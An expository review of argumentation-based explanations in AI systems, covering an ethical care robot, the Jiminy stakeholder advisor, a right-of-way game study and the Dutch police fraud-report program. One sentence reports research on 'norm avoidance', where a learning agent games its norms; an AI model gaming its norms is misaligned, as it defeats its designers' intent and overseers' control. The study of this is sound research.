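In the main example, it is time for a patient's medication, the robot has reminded him, he has refused, and the battery is full. These are the values on the four duties that matter most here:

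| Action | Readiness | Minimise harm | Do good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The other values are all 0, except that reminding him again violates the duty to honour commitments by 1.

Like Fan and Toni, Liao and colleagues use assumption-based argumentation. Each assumption is that an action's duty values, taken together, are acceptable. Four arguments each recommend an action on such an assumption, for example "warn, because the values of warning are acceptable". No argument recommends remind or engage, because neither action satisfies a duty. Six more arguments come from the ranking and have the form "the values of charging are not acceptable, because those of warning are, and clause 7 ranks warning above charging".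 The argument quoted here attacks every argument that assumes the values of charging are acceptable.

Clause 7 ranks one action above another if it does better on harm by at least 1, worse by no more than 1 on commitments and 2 on doing good, and no worse on preventing immobility. Warning does better than charging by 2 on harm and equally well on commitments, doing good and preventing immobility, so the clause ranks warning higher. Warning does worse on readiness and autonomy, but clause 7 sets those bounds at −4, which allows the largest loss possible on the scale.

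Three arguments attack charging, one each from warning, notifying and seeking a task. Warning also defeats notifying, because the two differ only in that notifying violates autonomy more, and it defeats seeking a task by clause 7. The attacks from notifying and seeking a task therefore fail, but the attack from warning succeeds because nothing attacks it. The explanation for "warn" is that its values have no attacker. The explanation for "charge" is the attack that defeated it, which has the values of warning and clause 7 as its premises.

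Liao and colleagues paraphrase these explanations in terms of duties, but their paraphrases are less precise than the graph. They write that warning's benefit in preventing harm overrides its violations of autonomy and of the duty to do good. But the ranking only compares actions with one another, not an action's merits with its own faults. It would be more useful for a carer to know that autonomy had no influence on the choice between warning and charging.

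### From a low battery to a decision

The original robot treats all its perceptions as facts. Liao and colleagues add a second graph for cases in which perceptions conflict. Suppose the sensors report that the battery is low, fully charged and abnormal. Under the robot's two rules, a low battery is not fully charged, and a fully charged battery is not low if it is normal. "Low", "fully charged" and "normal" are assumptions, while "abnormal" is a fact. The fact defeats the assumption that the battery is normal, so the argument from "fully charged" to "not low" fails. The argument from "low" to "not fully charged" still stands, so the robot concludes that the battery is low.

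The robot then needs new duty values. Charging now satisfies readiness by 2 instead of 1, while reminding and engaging violate it by 2. The robot still chooses to warn, because clause 7 applies regardless of any loss of readiness. A carer who finds the robot warning a patient could therefore prove that the battery is nearly empty without changing what the robot does.

Liao and colleagues state that the rules in this situation are the same as before, but by their own numbers one is missing. Charging now exceeds seeking a task by 3 on readiness and falls short by 2 on doing good, which is exactly what clause 9 requires. Clause 4 still ranks seeking a task above charging, so each now attacks the other. Warning wins with or without the missing rule, but the omission would matter if warning and notifying were not available.

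The explanation also leaves out how the robot gets its duty values. One graph explains why the robot believes that its battery is low, and the other explains why it warns, given the duty values. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, turns the perceptions into those values, but neither graph includes it. The program learned the tree from examples that the project ethicist supplied. A carer can see that warning scores 1 on harm after a refusal, but cannot see why it gets that score.

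### What the proof covers

Liao and colleagues offer a proof that the original agent could choose an action exactly when the action's argument belongs to at least one admissible set of the graph. If this held in general, the graph would be a complete explanation. It would not be an intrinsic one, because the robot chooses by sorting its actions with the ranking and does not need the graph.

The graph matches the robot in more than its answers, since it uses the robot's own duty values and clauses. But it may still include a comparison that the robot never made. The sorted list is warn, notify, seek task, charge, engage, remind, and a sorting routine can produce that order without comparing warn with charge directly.

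The proof also needs conditions that it does not state. The graph leaves out actions that satisfy no duty (unless no available action satisfies any), on the ground that they are less preferable from the start. The ranking does not support that assumption. Suppose the robot could either charge, with the values in the table, or stand still, with 0 on every duty. Clause 7 ranks standing still higher because it avoids the harm, but the graph has no argument for standing still and would select charging.

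A different problem arises if the ranking doesn't put the actions in a consistent order. For example, three actions might do the patient equal good and differ only in contact and autonomy. Staying to chat scores 1 on contact and −1 on autonomy, looking in briefly scores 0 on both, and keeping away scores −1 and 1. By clause 6, chatting beats looking in and looking in beats keeping away, but no clause compares chatting with keeping away. In the graph, chatting defeats looking in, the only attacker of keeping away, so chatting and keeping away are both acceptable, although the agent's own ordering puts only chatting at the top.

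The robot's decision tree determines whether it ever faces such choices. In the published example, the graph and the ranking both select the warning action, and the explanation is faithful to the ranking. Adding an argument for every action would solve the first problem. Solving the second would require either a better-behaved ranking or a narrower theorem.

### What a carer could challenge

Suppose the robot perceives that the patient refused his medication, but the carer knows he had already taken it. The design can in principle act on her correction, because the decision tree would produce new duty values and the program builds its action and ranking rules from such values as it runs. In the published example, however, only the claims about the battery are assumptions. "Refused medication" is a fact, so no argument can attack it. The definitions would let a designer make it an assumption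 instead, so that the carer's objection could enter the graph. Her correction would apply only to this patient at this moment.

She might instead accept the facts but dispute how much a duty counts here. She might say that a warning would harm this patient because he is anxious, so warning should score −1 on harm instead of 1. The graph cannot represent this objection, because only another action that the ranking prefers can attack an action's values. Somebody would have to change the decision tree or its output.

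Even then she might regret the change, because with that one value altered, notifying ranks highest and the robot reports the patient to the overseer without a warning. If she also persuades somebody that notifying harms the patient, the robot returns to its waiting position. A system that let carers dispute duty values would need to show them these consequences before they confirmed a change.

The carer's most serious objection may be to the ranking itself, because clause 7 lets any reduction in harm outweigh any loss of autonomy. Liao and colleagues at first describe the clauses as open to attack, but then restrict the assumptions to duty values for simplicity. To change clause 7, ethicists would have to judge a new case and GenEth would have to learn the ranking again, a global change that would affect every robot using it. The carer could not find out which of the ethicists' judgements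 to dispute, because the model does not link clauses to the cases behind them. Liao and colleagues leave that link to future work, but it is probably the most important missing feature for contesting the ranking.

### The Jiminy advisor and the call to the police

The care robot depends on ethicists who agree. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, start from people who do not. They propose an advisor, named after Pinocchio's conscience, that combines the norms of everyone with a stake in a machine's behaviour. Their example is a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where the law forbids it. The home can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. Five arguments bear on the police:

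- The parents argue against calling them, because the home should alert the parents and leave the matter to them.
- The law requires the call, because a minor who smokes marijuana is breaking the law.
- The manufacturer argues against it, to protect its customers' privacy.
- The teenager argues that smoking for a medical purpose is not illegal.
- An observation shows that the smoking is recreational.

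The observation defeats the teenager's argument. The law's argument attacks those of the parents and the manufacturer, and they attack it back, which leaves two maximal admissible sets. Both contain the observation. One also contains the law's argument, and the other contains the arguments of the parents and the manufacturer.

To choose between them, the advisor looks for the "maximal extent of agreement" over the values that the arguments promote. It ranks legality first, then responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers and health. Under what the paper calls the democratic principle, one set is at least as good as another if, for each value in the second, the first has a value that ranks at least as high. The law's set contains legality, which ranks above every value in the other set, so the home calls the police. The method doesn't count stakeholders or arguments, and two of the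 three stakeholders oppose the call, so "agreement" is a loose term for the result.

An explanation that cites only the winning arguments would be circular. The law's argument stands because the parents' argument fails, and the parents' argument fails because the law's stands. The same reasoning could equally favour the parents. The order of the values, together with the rule for comparing sets, broke the tie. If responsibility ranked above legality, the home would not contact the police. Under the elitist principle, the paper's alternative rule, the two sets tie even with the original order. *Building Jiminy Cricket* includes the choice between the sets in its explanation and recommends showing the losing sets as well.

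The family can therefore challenge either the facts or the order of values. If they show that the smoking was medical, the teenager's argument defeats the law's, and the home does not call the police under any order of values. To challenge the order, they would need access to it, and the model takes it as given. The paper suggests that certification authorities might supply the order and that users could set it for less critical systems. It also acknowledges that settling the order might take another layer of argument.

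A later version, *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023), drops the fixed order of values because stakeholders may never agree on one. Its example is a smart speaker whose recordings point to a grave danger to society. The speaker's user wants privacy but also wants such threats reported. The legal system requires compliance with the law, and the manufacturer wants to collect data without permission when there is danger. The advisor first checks each stakeholder's conclusions separately and finds that they conflict. It then puts all the arguments into one graph, which leaves two options, either to protect privacy or to report the threat and collect data without permission.

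Next, the advisor lets arguments combine norms from different stakeholders. The manufacturer's norm that a company registered in Norway does business there combines with the law's norm that such companies must follow European data protection rules. This creates a new argument and leaves three rival sets instead of two. The advisor ranks the stakeholders only as a last resort, using rules that depend on the situation. Here the law takes priority over the manufacturer because the speaker collects data, and over the user because there is danger, so the speaker should obey the law and the data protection rules and report the threat.

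In the final graph, nothing defeats the argument for obeying the law, but only because the ranking removed two attacks on it. *The Jiminy Advisor* acknowledges that a recommendation depends on whether the advisor ranked the stakeholders and on the stage at which it stopped. Without these two facts, an explanation would omit part of the cause, even though the graph counts as intrinsic because the advisor uses it to make the recommendation. Stakeholders can amend their norms between decisions, which would also change later recommendations, but the ranking rules are again given in advance.

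Neither the care robot's explanations nor the Jiminy advisor's have been tested with users. The evidence consists of worked examples and proofs, so it is unknown whether a carer would understand clause 7 or whether a family would notice that the order of values had determined the outcome.

More recent work has moved towards agents that learn. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) uses argument-based advisors to supervise agents that learn by trial and error, and tests them in simulated taxi environments. The arguments determine whether a norm applies in a given situation, while the agent learns how to act. The argument graph can explain why the advisor found a violation, but not why the agent acted as it did. Alcaraz also identifies a problem he calls norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to game its norms instead of behaving as its designer intended.

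## A right-of-way game between people and software agents

No user has yet judged the explanations from the care robot or the Jiminy advisor. Raymond, Gunes and Prorok (2019), in *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction*, showed their system's explanations to 35 people, who played a computer game in which a person and several software agents cross the same grid and have to work out who gives way to whom.

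### From a rulebook to a dialogue

Their architecture, X-CORE (explainable conflict resolution), turns written rules into an argument graph that all the agents share. A designer first turns each rule into an argument with a test, a small function that returns true or false for a particular agent in a particular situation. The designer then draws an attack from each rule to any rule it overrides. The only argument that needs no test is the motion, which is the claim "I have right of way".

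In the paper's smallest example, the arguments "I am an ambulance" and "I am a fire engine" both attack the motion. If the ambulance argument also attacks the fire engine argument, ambulances have priority over fire engines. Reversing that attack gives fire engines priority.

When two agents' paths conflict, one opens with the motion and they take turns replying. Each reply must attack the other agent's last argument and pass its own test for the agent using it. Agents cannot repeat a move or use an argument that an earlier argument attacks. The first agent without a reply loses and gives way.

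The easiest rule set in the game has two rules:

- *a*: My rank is higher than yours.
- *b*: I am tasked and you are not.

Both attack the motion, and *b* attacks *a* because a task counts regardless of rank. Suppose agent 1 has rank 2 and a task, while agent 2 has rank 4 and no task. Agent 1 opens with the motion. Agent 2 replies with *a*, which passes its test because 4 is more than 2. Agent 1 replies with *b*, which nothing attacks, so agent 2 gives way. If agent 2 opens instead, agent 1 can reply with *b* immediately and win again.

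Who opens matters only when the agents have the same rank and neither has a task. In that case, no argument against the motion passes its test, so whoever opens gets the right of way, even though the written rules give it to neither.

The graph does not record who is speaking, so *b* attacks the motion even when the same agent makes both moves. Agent 1's winning argument therefore attacks agent 1's own claim, and no admissible set contains that claim. The dialogue still gives the right answer, because a reply only has to attack the other side's last argument.

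### Why the hint includes a losing argument

X-CORE's vocabulary for explanations comes from Fan and Toni (2015), *On Computing Explanations in Argumentation*. They observed that an argument's membership in an admissible set is a poor explanation of why the argument is good, because the set may also contain unrelated arguments.

Their example is an earlier version of the London accommodation problem. The program chooses the college hall, and the arguments "why not the hotel?" and "why not the Ritz?" attack this choice. Three arguments answer them: the hotel is not quiet, the Ritz is fully booked, and neither is cheap. The graph also contains the argument that London has good public transport. This argument conflicts with no other, so it can join an admissible set, but it does not help defend the choice of the hall.

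Fan and Toni exclude it by requiring every argument in an explanation to defend the same argument, called the topic. An argument defends the topic if it is the topic, if it attacks one of the topic's attackers, or if a chain of such defences connects them. An admissible set that meets this condition is called related admissible, and each such set is an explanation of its topic. The hall has five such explanations. The shortest gives one reason, that neither rival is cheap, and the longest gives all three.

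As in the hotel problem, the full list of reasons is most useful to someone who wants to contest the choice. Here, that list is the longest explanation. Alcaraz uses the same definition to explain his advisors' verdicts.

These sets contain only arguments from the winning side. Raymond and colleagues also wanted to show why the other side's argument failed, so they defined a contrastive explanation as one that includes the final winning argument and at least one losing argument. In the two-rule example, the hint pairs agent 1's task with agent 2's higher rank. An officer told only about the task might suspect that the software had overlooked her rank. The pair shows her that her rank was considered but outweighed. This pair is not an explanation in Fan and Toni's sense, because *b* attacks *a* and an admissible set cannot contain both.

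### The study

In the game Busy Barracks, the player is a military official who starts with 50 units of fuel and has to reach a destination with as much left as possible. The player loses one unit for each move or wait, five for each collision, and one for every ten seconds that pass. Eight software agents move at the same time as the player. Four have priority over the player and keep going, while the other four change course. A player who misjudges an agent either collides with it or makes an unnecessary detour.

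Participants had the rules on a sheet of paper and could see each agent's properties and planned path. Raymond and colleagues recruited students and staff at their university, aged 20 to 39, and assigned each to one rule set:

| Rule set | Rules | Properties | Players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Medium | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Hard | 9 | 6 | 12 |

Each participant played one round with hints and one without, in alternating order. The map and the agents' behaviour did not depend on the rule set, so any difference in score came from how well people coped with the rules.

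For each player, the researchers calculated how much the result changed when hints were available. They first tested whether the three groups differed at all (a Kruskal-Wallis test), then compared the groups two at a time (one-sided Mann-Whitney tests). The second kind of test matches every player in one group with every player in the other and counts how often one gained more. The percentages below convert those counts into the share of pairs in which the player with the harder rules gained more from the hints:

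| Effect of hints | All three groups | Hard against easy | Hard against medium | Medium against easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score | p = 0.003 | 91% (p = 0.0004) | 76% (p = 0.015) | 63% (p = 0.147) |
| Fewer collisions | p = 0.007 | 84% (p = 0.002) | 78% (p = 0.008) | 55% (p = 0.346) |
| Less time | p = 0.16 | 71% (p = 0.04) | not reported | not reported |
| Game felt less challenging | p = 0.005 | 88% (p = 0.001) | 70% (p = 0.047) | 70% (p = 0.056) |

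Hints clearly helped people more under nine rules than under two. The evidence on time is weak, since the test comparing all three groups found no significant difference. The measures in the first three rows also overlap, because collisions and delays both use up fuel and the score is the fuel left over.

Players scored higher with hints than without under the hard rules (p = 0.019) and lower under the easy rules (p = 0.03). The lower scores are plausible, because reading a hint may take longer than applying two simple rules. But the evidence that hints can do harm is only suggestive. The test treated the two rounds as if different people had played them, when a paired test would have fitted the design better. It was also one of more than twenty tests, and the paper reports no correction for multiple comparisons.

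The interviews fit the same pattern. Six of the 11 players with easy rules did not find the hints useful. With medium rules, four of 12 did not, while five used them to check their own reasoning. With hard rules, nine of 12 found them very useful and mostly relied on them to decide what to do. Raymond's doctoral thesis, *Explanations for Autonomous Agents* (2022), concludes that complexity is "a determining factor" in whether explanations are useful to people.

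### The reasons or the answer?

Raymond and colleagues wanted both rounds to contain everything a player needed to decide, so that only the explanation would differ. Players without hints had all the data, but a hint also reveals the result of applying the rules to that data, because anyone who sees the winning argument knows who has priority.

This could account for the whole effect. Working out priority under time pressure is much harder with nine rules than with two, so being given the answer saves more effort under the hard rules. A plain "give way" sign might have produced the same results. The nine players who mostly relied on the hints may have treated them as such signs.

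A third round that showed players who had priority, but not why, would have tested whether the reasons in the full hint helped more than the answer alone. Without that comparison, the study supports the claim that this kind of help is more useful when the rules are complicated, but not that the arguments were what helped.

Another way to find out is to measure what people learn. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) treats learning and accuracy as separate outcomes. It also compares three kinds of explanation, which contrast the right choice with the choice a person would probably have made, a random choice, or a choice the person has entered. Busy Barracks takes its losing argument from the dialogue, regardless of what the player was thinking. About half the players played the round with hints first, so their second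 round could have shown whether they had learned the rules, but Raymond and colleagues tested the effect of order only on the questionnaire answers.

The software agents also never made mistakes. A player who obeyed every hint without reading the reasons would have made the right choice every time, so the study could not show whether the reasons help people notice a wrong answer. Other experiments have looked at that question.

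### A true hint that omits most of the dialogue

The hints are faithful to the software agent's decision because they come from the record of the dialogue that determines whether the agent keeps going or changes course. Raymond and colleagues call the explanations post hoc only because X-CORE produces them after the dialogue has ended. X-CORE does not fit a second model to the decision, so the explanation of the agent's move is intrinsic. The hints do not explain the player's move, because the software argues on the player's behalf in the background and the player then decides independently.

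The hint is still incomplete, partly because the agents choose at random among their valid arguments. Suppose an agent has both a task and the higher rank. It can answer the motion with either and win. A player who sees only the argument from rank might conclude that a promotion would have given her priority, even though the agent's task would still have defeated her.

In the two-rule game, the random choice affects only the explanation. The same is true of any rule set in which every rule either overrides or gives way to every other, because the agent with the strongest valid argument always has a reply available. It can affect the winner if some rules have no order between them. Suppose a designer adds a third argument:

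- *c*: I am carrying a patient.

Argument *c* attacks the motion, but *b* and *c* do not attack each other. Agent 1 has a task and opens with the motion. Agent 2 has a higher rank and a patient on board. If agent 2 replies with *c*, agent 1 has no answer and gives way. If agent 2 replies with *a* instead, agent 1 answers with *b*. Agent 2 cannot then use *c*, because *c* does not attack *b*, so it loses even though *c* would have won. A dispute tree would avoid this problem because it has to include every objection to the motion.

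The paper prints only the easy rule set in full and states that the agents always play optimally, so the harder sets may contain no such gap. If one does have a gap, the hint would describe the dialogue accurately but would not show that a different random choice would have reversed the outcome.

Showing only two arguments causes another problem in long dialogues. A contrastive explanation is defined as including the final winning argument and a losing one, but the winning argument does not have to attack the losing one. After five moves, a hint could pair the last argument with an early one that a different argument had defeated. This cannot happen under the easy rules, where no dialogue lasts longer than three moves.

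### Nobody could answer back

A player could ignore a hint but could not reply to it. The dialogue was hidden, the ranks and tasks on the screen were always correct, and the rules were fixed. A player who thought a rule was unfair could act on this only by driving on and colliding.

Raymond and colleagues point out that an argument can pass its test when the agent using it is mistaken, because the test relies on that agent's information. The architecture could also let players contest such mistakes. If a player showed that an agent's rank was out of date, the software could correct the rank and run the dialogue again. The change would be local, but it would also affect later conflicts involving that agent.

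Challenging a rule would have wider effects, because all the agents share the graph and any change would apply to every later conflict. A designer can change how the agents behave by adding or removing one argument or changing an attack, as in the example of the ambulance and the fire engine. The architecture has no procedure for a player to propose such a change and gives nobody the authority to decide on it.

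It would also need a different kind of dialogue. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the permitted moves and the conditions for ending a dialogue depend on whether the participants are seeking information, deliberating or negotiating. X-CORE's dialogue applies agreed rules to decide which of two parties gets a piece of space. A dispute about the rules themselves needs a format that lets someone introduce an argument the designer did not foresee.

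*Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges*, by Rago, Li and Toni, comes closer to this. In its model, people and AI systems each have their own quantitative argument graph and share parts of it to resolve a disagreement. The gap remains in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), which describes a robot that uses argument graphs to settle conflicts between its users' preferences. The robot gives no reason for its choice, and the paper leaves explanations and challenges to future work.

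### When a reason is too private to give

X-CORE assumes that the agents know everything relevant about each other. In *Agree to Disagree*, Raymond, Malencia and colleagues (2021) drop this assumption. In their example, Belle and Cadence both want a priority seat on a bus. They agree that age counts and that a serious health condition counts for more, but neither knows the other's age or health. Cadence asks for the seat. Belle replies that she may be older, and has to reveal that she is 60 to make the point. Cadence can answer by giving her own age, if she is older, or by disclosing a health condition.

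Each disclosure uses up part of an agent's fixed privacy budget. An agent can therefore lose because it has run out of valid arguments, in which case it has reason to accept the result, or because it has too little budget left to use a valid argument. The paper calls the second case subjective unfairness, because the loser gives way while still believing that it should have won. That belief may be wrong, since the winner could have had a better argument in reserve.

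To make the dialogue work, the paper splits each argument according to who is using it and allows attacks only between opponents. This also removes an oddity in the two-rule graph, where an agent's winning argument attacked the agent's own claim.

The researchers compared four ways of choosing the next argument: at random, as in Busy Barracks, or by picking the one that uses the least of the budget, attacks the most other arguments, or has the fewest attackers. They ran 1,900 trials, each with 50 simulated agents and a randomly generated graph of 50 arguments. For a given budget, picking the argument with the fewest attackers led to the least unfairness, both in the agents' own view and when compared with the result under full information. Even with generous budgets, some methods stayed further from that result than others, so the choice of arguments can affect who wins as well as how much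 the loser learns.

They then simulated 16 speedboats meeting head-on in a channel. More sensitive facts, such as an undercover mission, took longer to clear for release, so a dialogue that used them left the losing boat less time to turn. Here the method that revealed the least sensitive facts first did worst on every measure, because those facts tended to make weak arguments. With the two methods that used the structure of the graph, boats almost never gave way while they still had a valid argument to make.

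The problem also applies to people, although none took part in these simulations. A passenger who would rather stand than describe her illness has a good argument for keeping her seat but chooses not to use it. If the system records only that she gave up the seat, reviewers cannot tell whether she withheld an argument or had none left.

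## The Dutch police system for online fraud reports

People who report online fraud are usually willing to tell the police everything, but don't know which facts matter in law. Since September 2019, the Dutch police website has offered a program that asks for those facts. The police and Utrecht University developed it together, and it uses an argument graph to decide what to ask and what to advise.

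The police wanted the system because many reports do not describe a crime. Security Management, a Dutch trade site, reported at the launch that the national centre for internet fraud received 42,000 reports a year, of which about 10,000 did not involve a criminal offence. Dozens of people had reported a web shop that sold air conditioners during a heatwave and never delivered them. The shop's Chinese supplier had let it down, so its customers had a claim for breach of contract but were not victims of fraud.

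The number of reports has remained high. Between January and April 2024, people reported online shopping fraud to the police about once every ten minutes, according to NL Times' *More online shopping fraud reports after two years of decline* (2024). People had used the program more than 300,000 times by the time Daphne Odekerken, who works on the system at the police, completed her doctoral thesis. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register listed the program as in use when its entry, *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, was last updated in November 2025.

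### Reading the complaint

A citizen first describes in her own words what happened. The program uses regular expressions (fixed patterns of characters), not a language model, to search her text for facts such as "the complainant paid" or "the product was not delivered". It then shows her the facts it found so she can correct them. The facts that remain enter the graph as premises that no argument can attack.

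The developers had also tried machine learning that predicted the advice directly from the text. Odekerken (2024), in *Arguing with incomplete information*, gives several reasons for abandoning it. It took no account of how incomplete the first description usually was, and nobody could explain its advice well. It also needed reliable past decisions to learn from, but analysts had often lacked the time to ask complainants all the relevant questions. Schraagen, Testerink and colleagues (2018) add that an explanation for the police has to make legal sense, so it should be based on facts such as somebody buying tickets that never arrived, rather than on the text's similarity to other texts.

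Reading the text is probably the most error-prone step. Odekerken's sample complaint, about a PlayStation, misspells "received" and never says whether the buyer paid. A pattern can miss a misspelt word, or find "paid" in "I never paid". Missing a fact does little harm if the program then asks about it. Recording a false fact is worse, because the program may not ask the question that would have exposed the mistake. The main safeguard is then the correction screen, which relies on the citizen reading it carefully. If she overlooks the error, the program will reason correctly from a false premise, and its explanation will accurately describe that reasoning.

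### Rules and exceptions

The rules start from Article 326 of the Dutch Criminal Code, which defines fraud as misleading someone through false contact details, deceptive tricks or an accumulation of lies. More specific rules connect these legal terms to facts that a citizen can confirm. Experts from the national centre and the Public Prosecution Service helped write them. The system has 43 rules, 15 facts that the program can ask about, and seven possible outcomes, including accepting the complaint, consulting a human expert, treating the matter as a civil case and rejecting the complaint.

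The program builds its arguments in a framework called ASPIC+. The program's rules usually hold but have exceptions. One argument attacks another by contradicting a conclusion in it that follows from one of these rules. A designer can rank some rules above others to settle which attacks succeed. The program uses Dung's cautious reading, so it accepts neither of two tied arguments.

Odekerken illustrates this with a man named John, who buys a bicycle from a web shop. The seller sends him a tracking code, John pays, and three days later he has no bicycle. Simplified rules for his case could read:

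- If the buyer has waited three days, he will probably not receive anything.
- If the seller sent a tracking code, the code may have been a trick.
- If the buyer paid, will probably not receive anything and may have been tricked, he is probably a victim of fraud.
- If the postal company is on strike, the buyer will eventually receive his goods.

The first three rules give an argument for fraud. The strike rule gives an argument that the bicycle is still coming. This attacks the step from a three-day wait to no delivery, and so defeats the whole argument for fraud. The strike argument wins outright, as it does in Odekerken's example, only if the strike rule ranks above the rule about waiting.

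### When the program stops asking

A conclusion is stable if no answer the citizen could still give would change its status. The program asks questions until all seven outcomes are stable. Suppose John mentions the tracking code and the wait but forgets to say whether he paid, and that the program can ask only about payment and a strike:

| What John has said | Argument for fraud | Could an answer change this? | Next step |
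|---|---|---|---|
| Code, three days' wait | none | yes, if he paid | ask about payment |
| He did not pay | none | no | stop: not fraud |
| He paid | stands | yes, if there is a strike | ask about a strike |
| He paid, and there is a strike | fails | no | stop: not fraud |
| He paid, and there is no strike | stands | no | stop: probably fraud |

John answers that he paid and that there is no strike, so the program concludes that he is probably a victim of fraud. If he had said that he had not paid, the program would not have asked about the strike. Once he says that he paid, the program has an argument for fraud, but it still asks about the strike because the answer could defeat that argument. When several questions could matter, the program asks them in an order of priority set by experts.

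Checking stability exactly is much harder with the full set of rules. Each of the 15 facts can be true, false or unknown, which gives over 14 million combinations. Some facts exclude others. For example, someone who never ordered a package cannot have received a fake proof of delivery. Even so, 5,443,200 combinations remain. Odekerken proves that the general problem is CoNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

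The police program therefore uses a shortcut that works through the rules without listing the combinations. In a test on 160,000 sets of facts, it took 1.7 milliseconds on average. It sometimes misses a stable conclusion, but Odekerken proves that it never labels an unstable conclusion stable. A citizen may therefore have to answer an unnecessary question, which seems better than ending the questions too soon.

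However, stability covers only the questions on the list, so the proof does not extend to exceptions that the designers left out. If nobody had thought of postal strikes, John's case would have become stable as soon as he said that he paid, and the program would have called it fraud even during a strike.

### Explaining a conclusion and its alternatives

In *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions*, Borg and Bex (2021) define explanations that a program can derive from any graph of this kind. To explain why an argument is accepted, their method collects the accepted arguments that defend it, directly or through a chain of attacks. To explain why an argument is not accepted, the method collects the attackers that the argument has no defence against. If there were a strike, the argument from the strike would explain why John's claim was not accepted.

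If there is no strike, no argument attacks John's claim, so none is needed to defend it and the explanation is empty. This follows from the definition but doesn't help John, who would want to see the argument's premises: he paid, he waited, and the code may have been a trick.

The method is more useful when there are several exceptions. Borg and Bex adapt an example from a police tool for checking web shops, because the police cannot publish the real system. Somebody has complained about a shop with a suspicious web address, which normally leads to the conclusion that the shop is fraudulent. There are two possible exceptions, and each has an answer:

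| Exception | Answer |
|---|---|
| The complainant withdrew the complaint | The police know the owner, so the complaint cannot be withdrawn |
| The chamber of commerce has registered the address | The registration recently lapsed |

The full explanation of why the shop is fraudulent contains both answers. An officer might ask a narrower, contrastive question, such as why the shop is fraudulent rather than exempt because of the withdrawn complaint. The method then keeps only the reasons why the conclusion stands that also explain why the alternative fails. This removes the registration, so the answer is that the police know the owner. If the officer does not name an alternative, the method instead uses every argument that directly attacks the conclusion, and the explanation again contains both answers.

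The example needs a bolder reading of the graph than the one the fraud intake program uses. The claim that the complainant withdrew the complaint and the claim that withdrawing it was impossible attack each other, as do the two claims about the registration. Under the program's cautious reading, none of these claims is accepted, so the shop does not count as fraudulent. Under the bolder reading, some acceptable sets of arguments contain the conclusion that the shop is fraudulent and others do not, and the method can explain either result. An officer would therefore need to know which reading the software used before relying on the explanation.

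### What citizens and officers see

Citizens do not see explanations generated by Borg and Bex's method. Odekerken describes a simpler solution for the outcome that most needs explaining, the advice not to file a complaint. The developers computed the smallest sets of facts that settle this outcome. There were few enough sets that they could write an explanation for each by hand. One explanation is that the case is probably not fraud because the buyer used a trusted web shop. The program compares the citizen's facts with these sets and shows the explanation for the first match.

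The explanation is intrinsic because the advice comes from the rules, and the matching keeps the prepared text faithful as long as somebody updates it when the rules change. But showing only the first match creates the same problem as showing one of several valid dispute trees in the hotel example. Suppose a buyer used a shop on the trusted list and also has not waited long enough, either of which is enough for rejection. She might see only the explanation about the shop, prove that the shop is a fake, and still get the same advice.

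Police analysts get more detail from the web shop tool, which combines an argument graph with a comparison to earlier cases. It shows the characteristics behind its advice, a comparable shop and what new information would change the advice. For example, a shop may look honest unless its payments go to a foreign bank account, which the analyst can check by making a payment. Analysts can also overrule what the software detected. If it detects a trustmark logo on the site of an unregistered shop, it generates an argument that the shop is misusing the logo. That argument fails if an analyst indicates that the image is not a trustmark.

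### How well it works and how people respond

Analysts assess the complaints that citizens submit, typically without relying on the program's advice. Odekerken reports that they and the program agree in around 85% of cases. Some disagreements arise because analysts have newer information, for instance about a shop that the police have since identified as fraudulent. A program that labelled all 42,000 reports in the launch figures as fraud would have been right about 76% of the time. This is only a rough comparison, because the actual program chooses among seven outcomes and the mix of complaints may have changed since the launch.

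The 85% also leaves out everyone who took the advice not to file. If the program wrongly discourages a victim, no analyst sees her complaint, so the error isn't counted. This kind of error matters most for contestability, and measuring it would require following up with people who didn't file. Citizens gave the program an average of 4.3 out of 5 in a poll shown immediately after use, before they could know whether the advice was right.

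*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024) reports two experiments that used a mock version of the program with representative samples of citizens. The first, with 717 people, compared explanations of the procedure, explanations of the reasons for the advice, and a combination of the two. All three made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second, with 1,005 people, tested explanations that told them how to get the result they wanted. In both experiments, every kind of explanation increased trust, perhaps because people appreciated that the government had made the effort.

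This finding is encouraging for a police force that wants people to trust its website, but it is little evidence of whether they can use an explanation to object. If describing the procedure raises trust as readily as giving the reasons, greater trust doesn't show that people have checked the reasons.

Police officers responded differently in an experiment on another mock system, which predicted suspects' escape routes. In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch officers three scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) in which they had to choose between two locations for closing off the area. The researchers varied whether the system's recommendation matched the officers' professional intuition and whether it came with an explanation, and collected 294 responses. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own judgement,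 and explanations had no effect on trust. The result doesn't apply directly to fraud intake because the system and task were too different, but it suggests that a good explanation alone may not persuade an analyst to reconsider.

### Who can challenge the facts and who can change the rules

A citizen can correct the facts that the program took from her text, and the program will recalculate its advice. She can also reject the advice, because according to the Algorithm Register she can always file her report and the police process every report, whatever the program recommended. This protects her more than any argument she could add to the graph, provided that she knows about it and the advice has not already discouraged her from filing. Both challenges affect only her own report.

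Analysts can affect many reports at once by editing the list of trusted web shops that the intake program uses. If an analyst removes a dishonest shop from the list, everyone who later reports that shop gets different advice.

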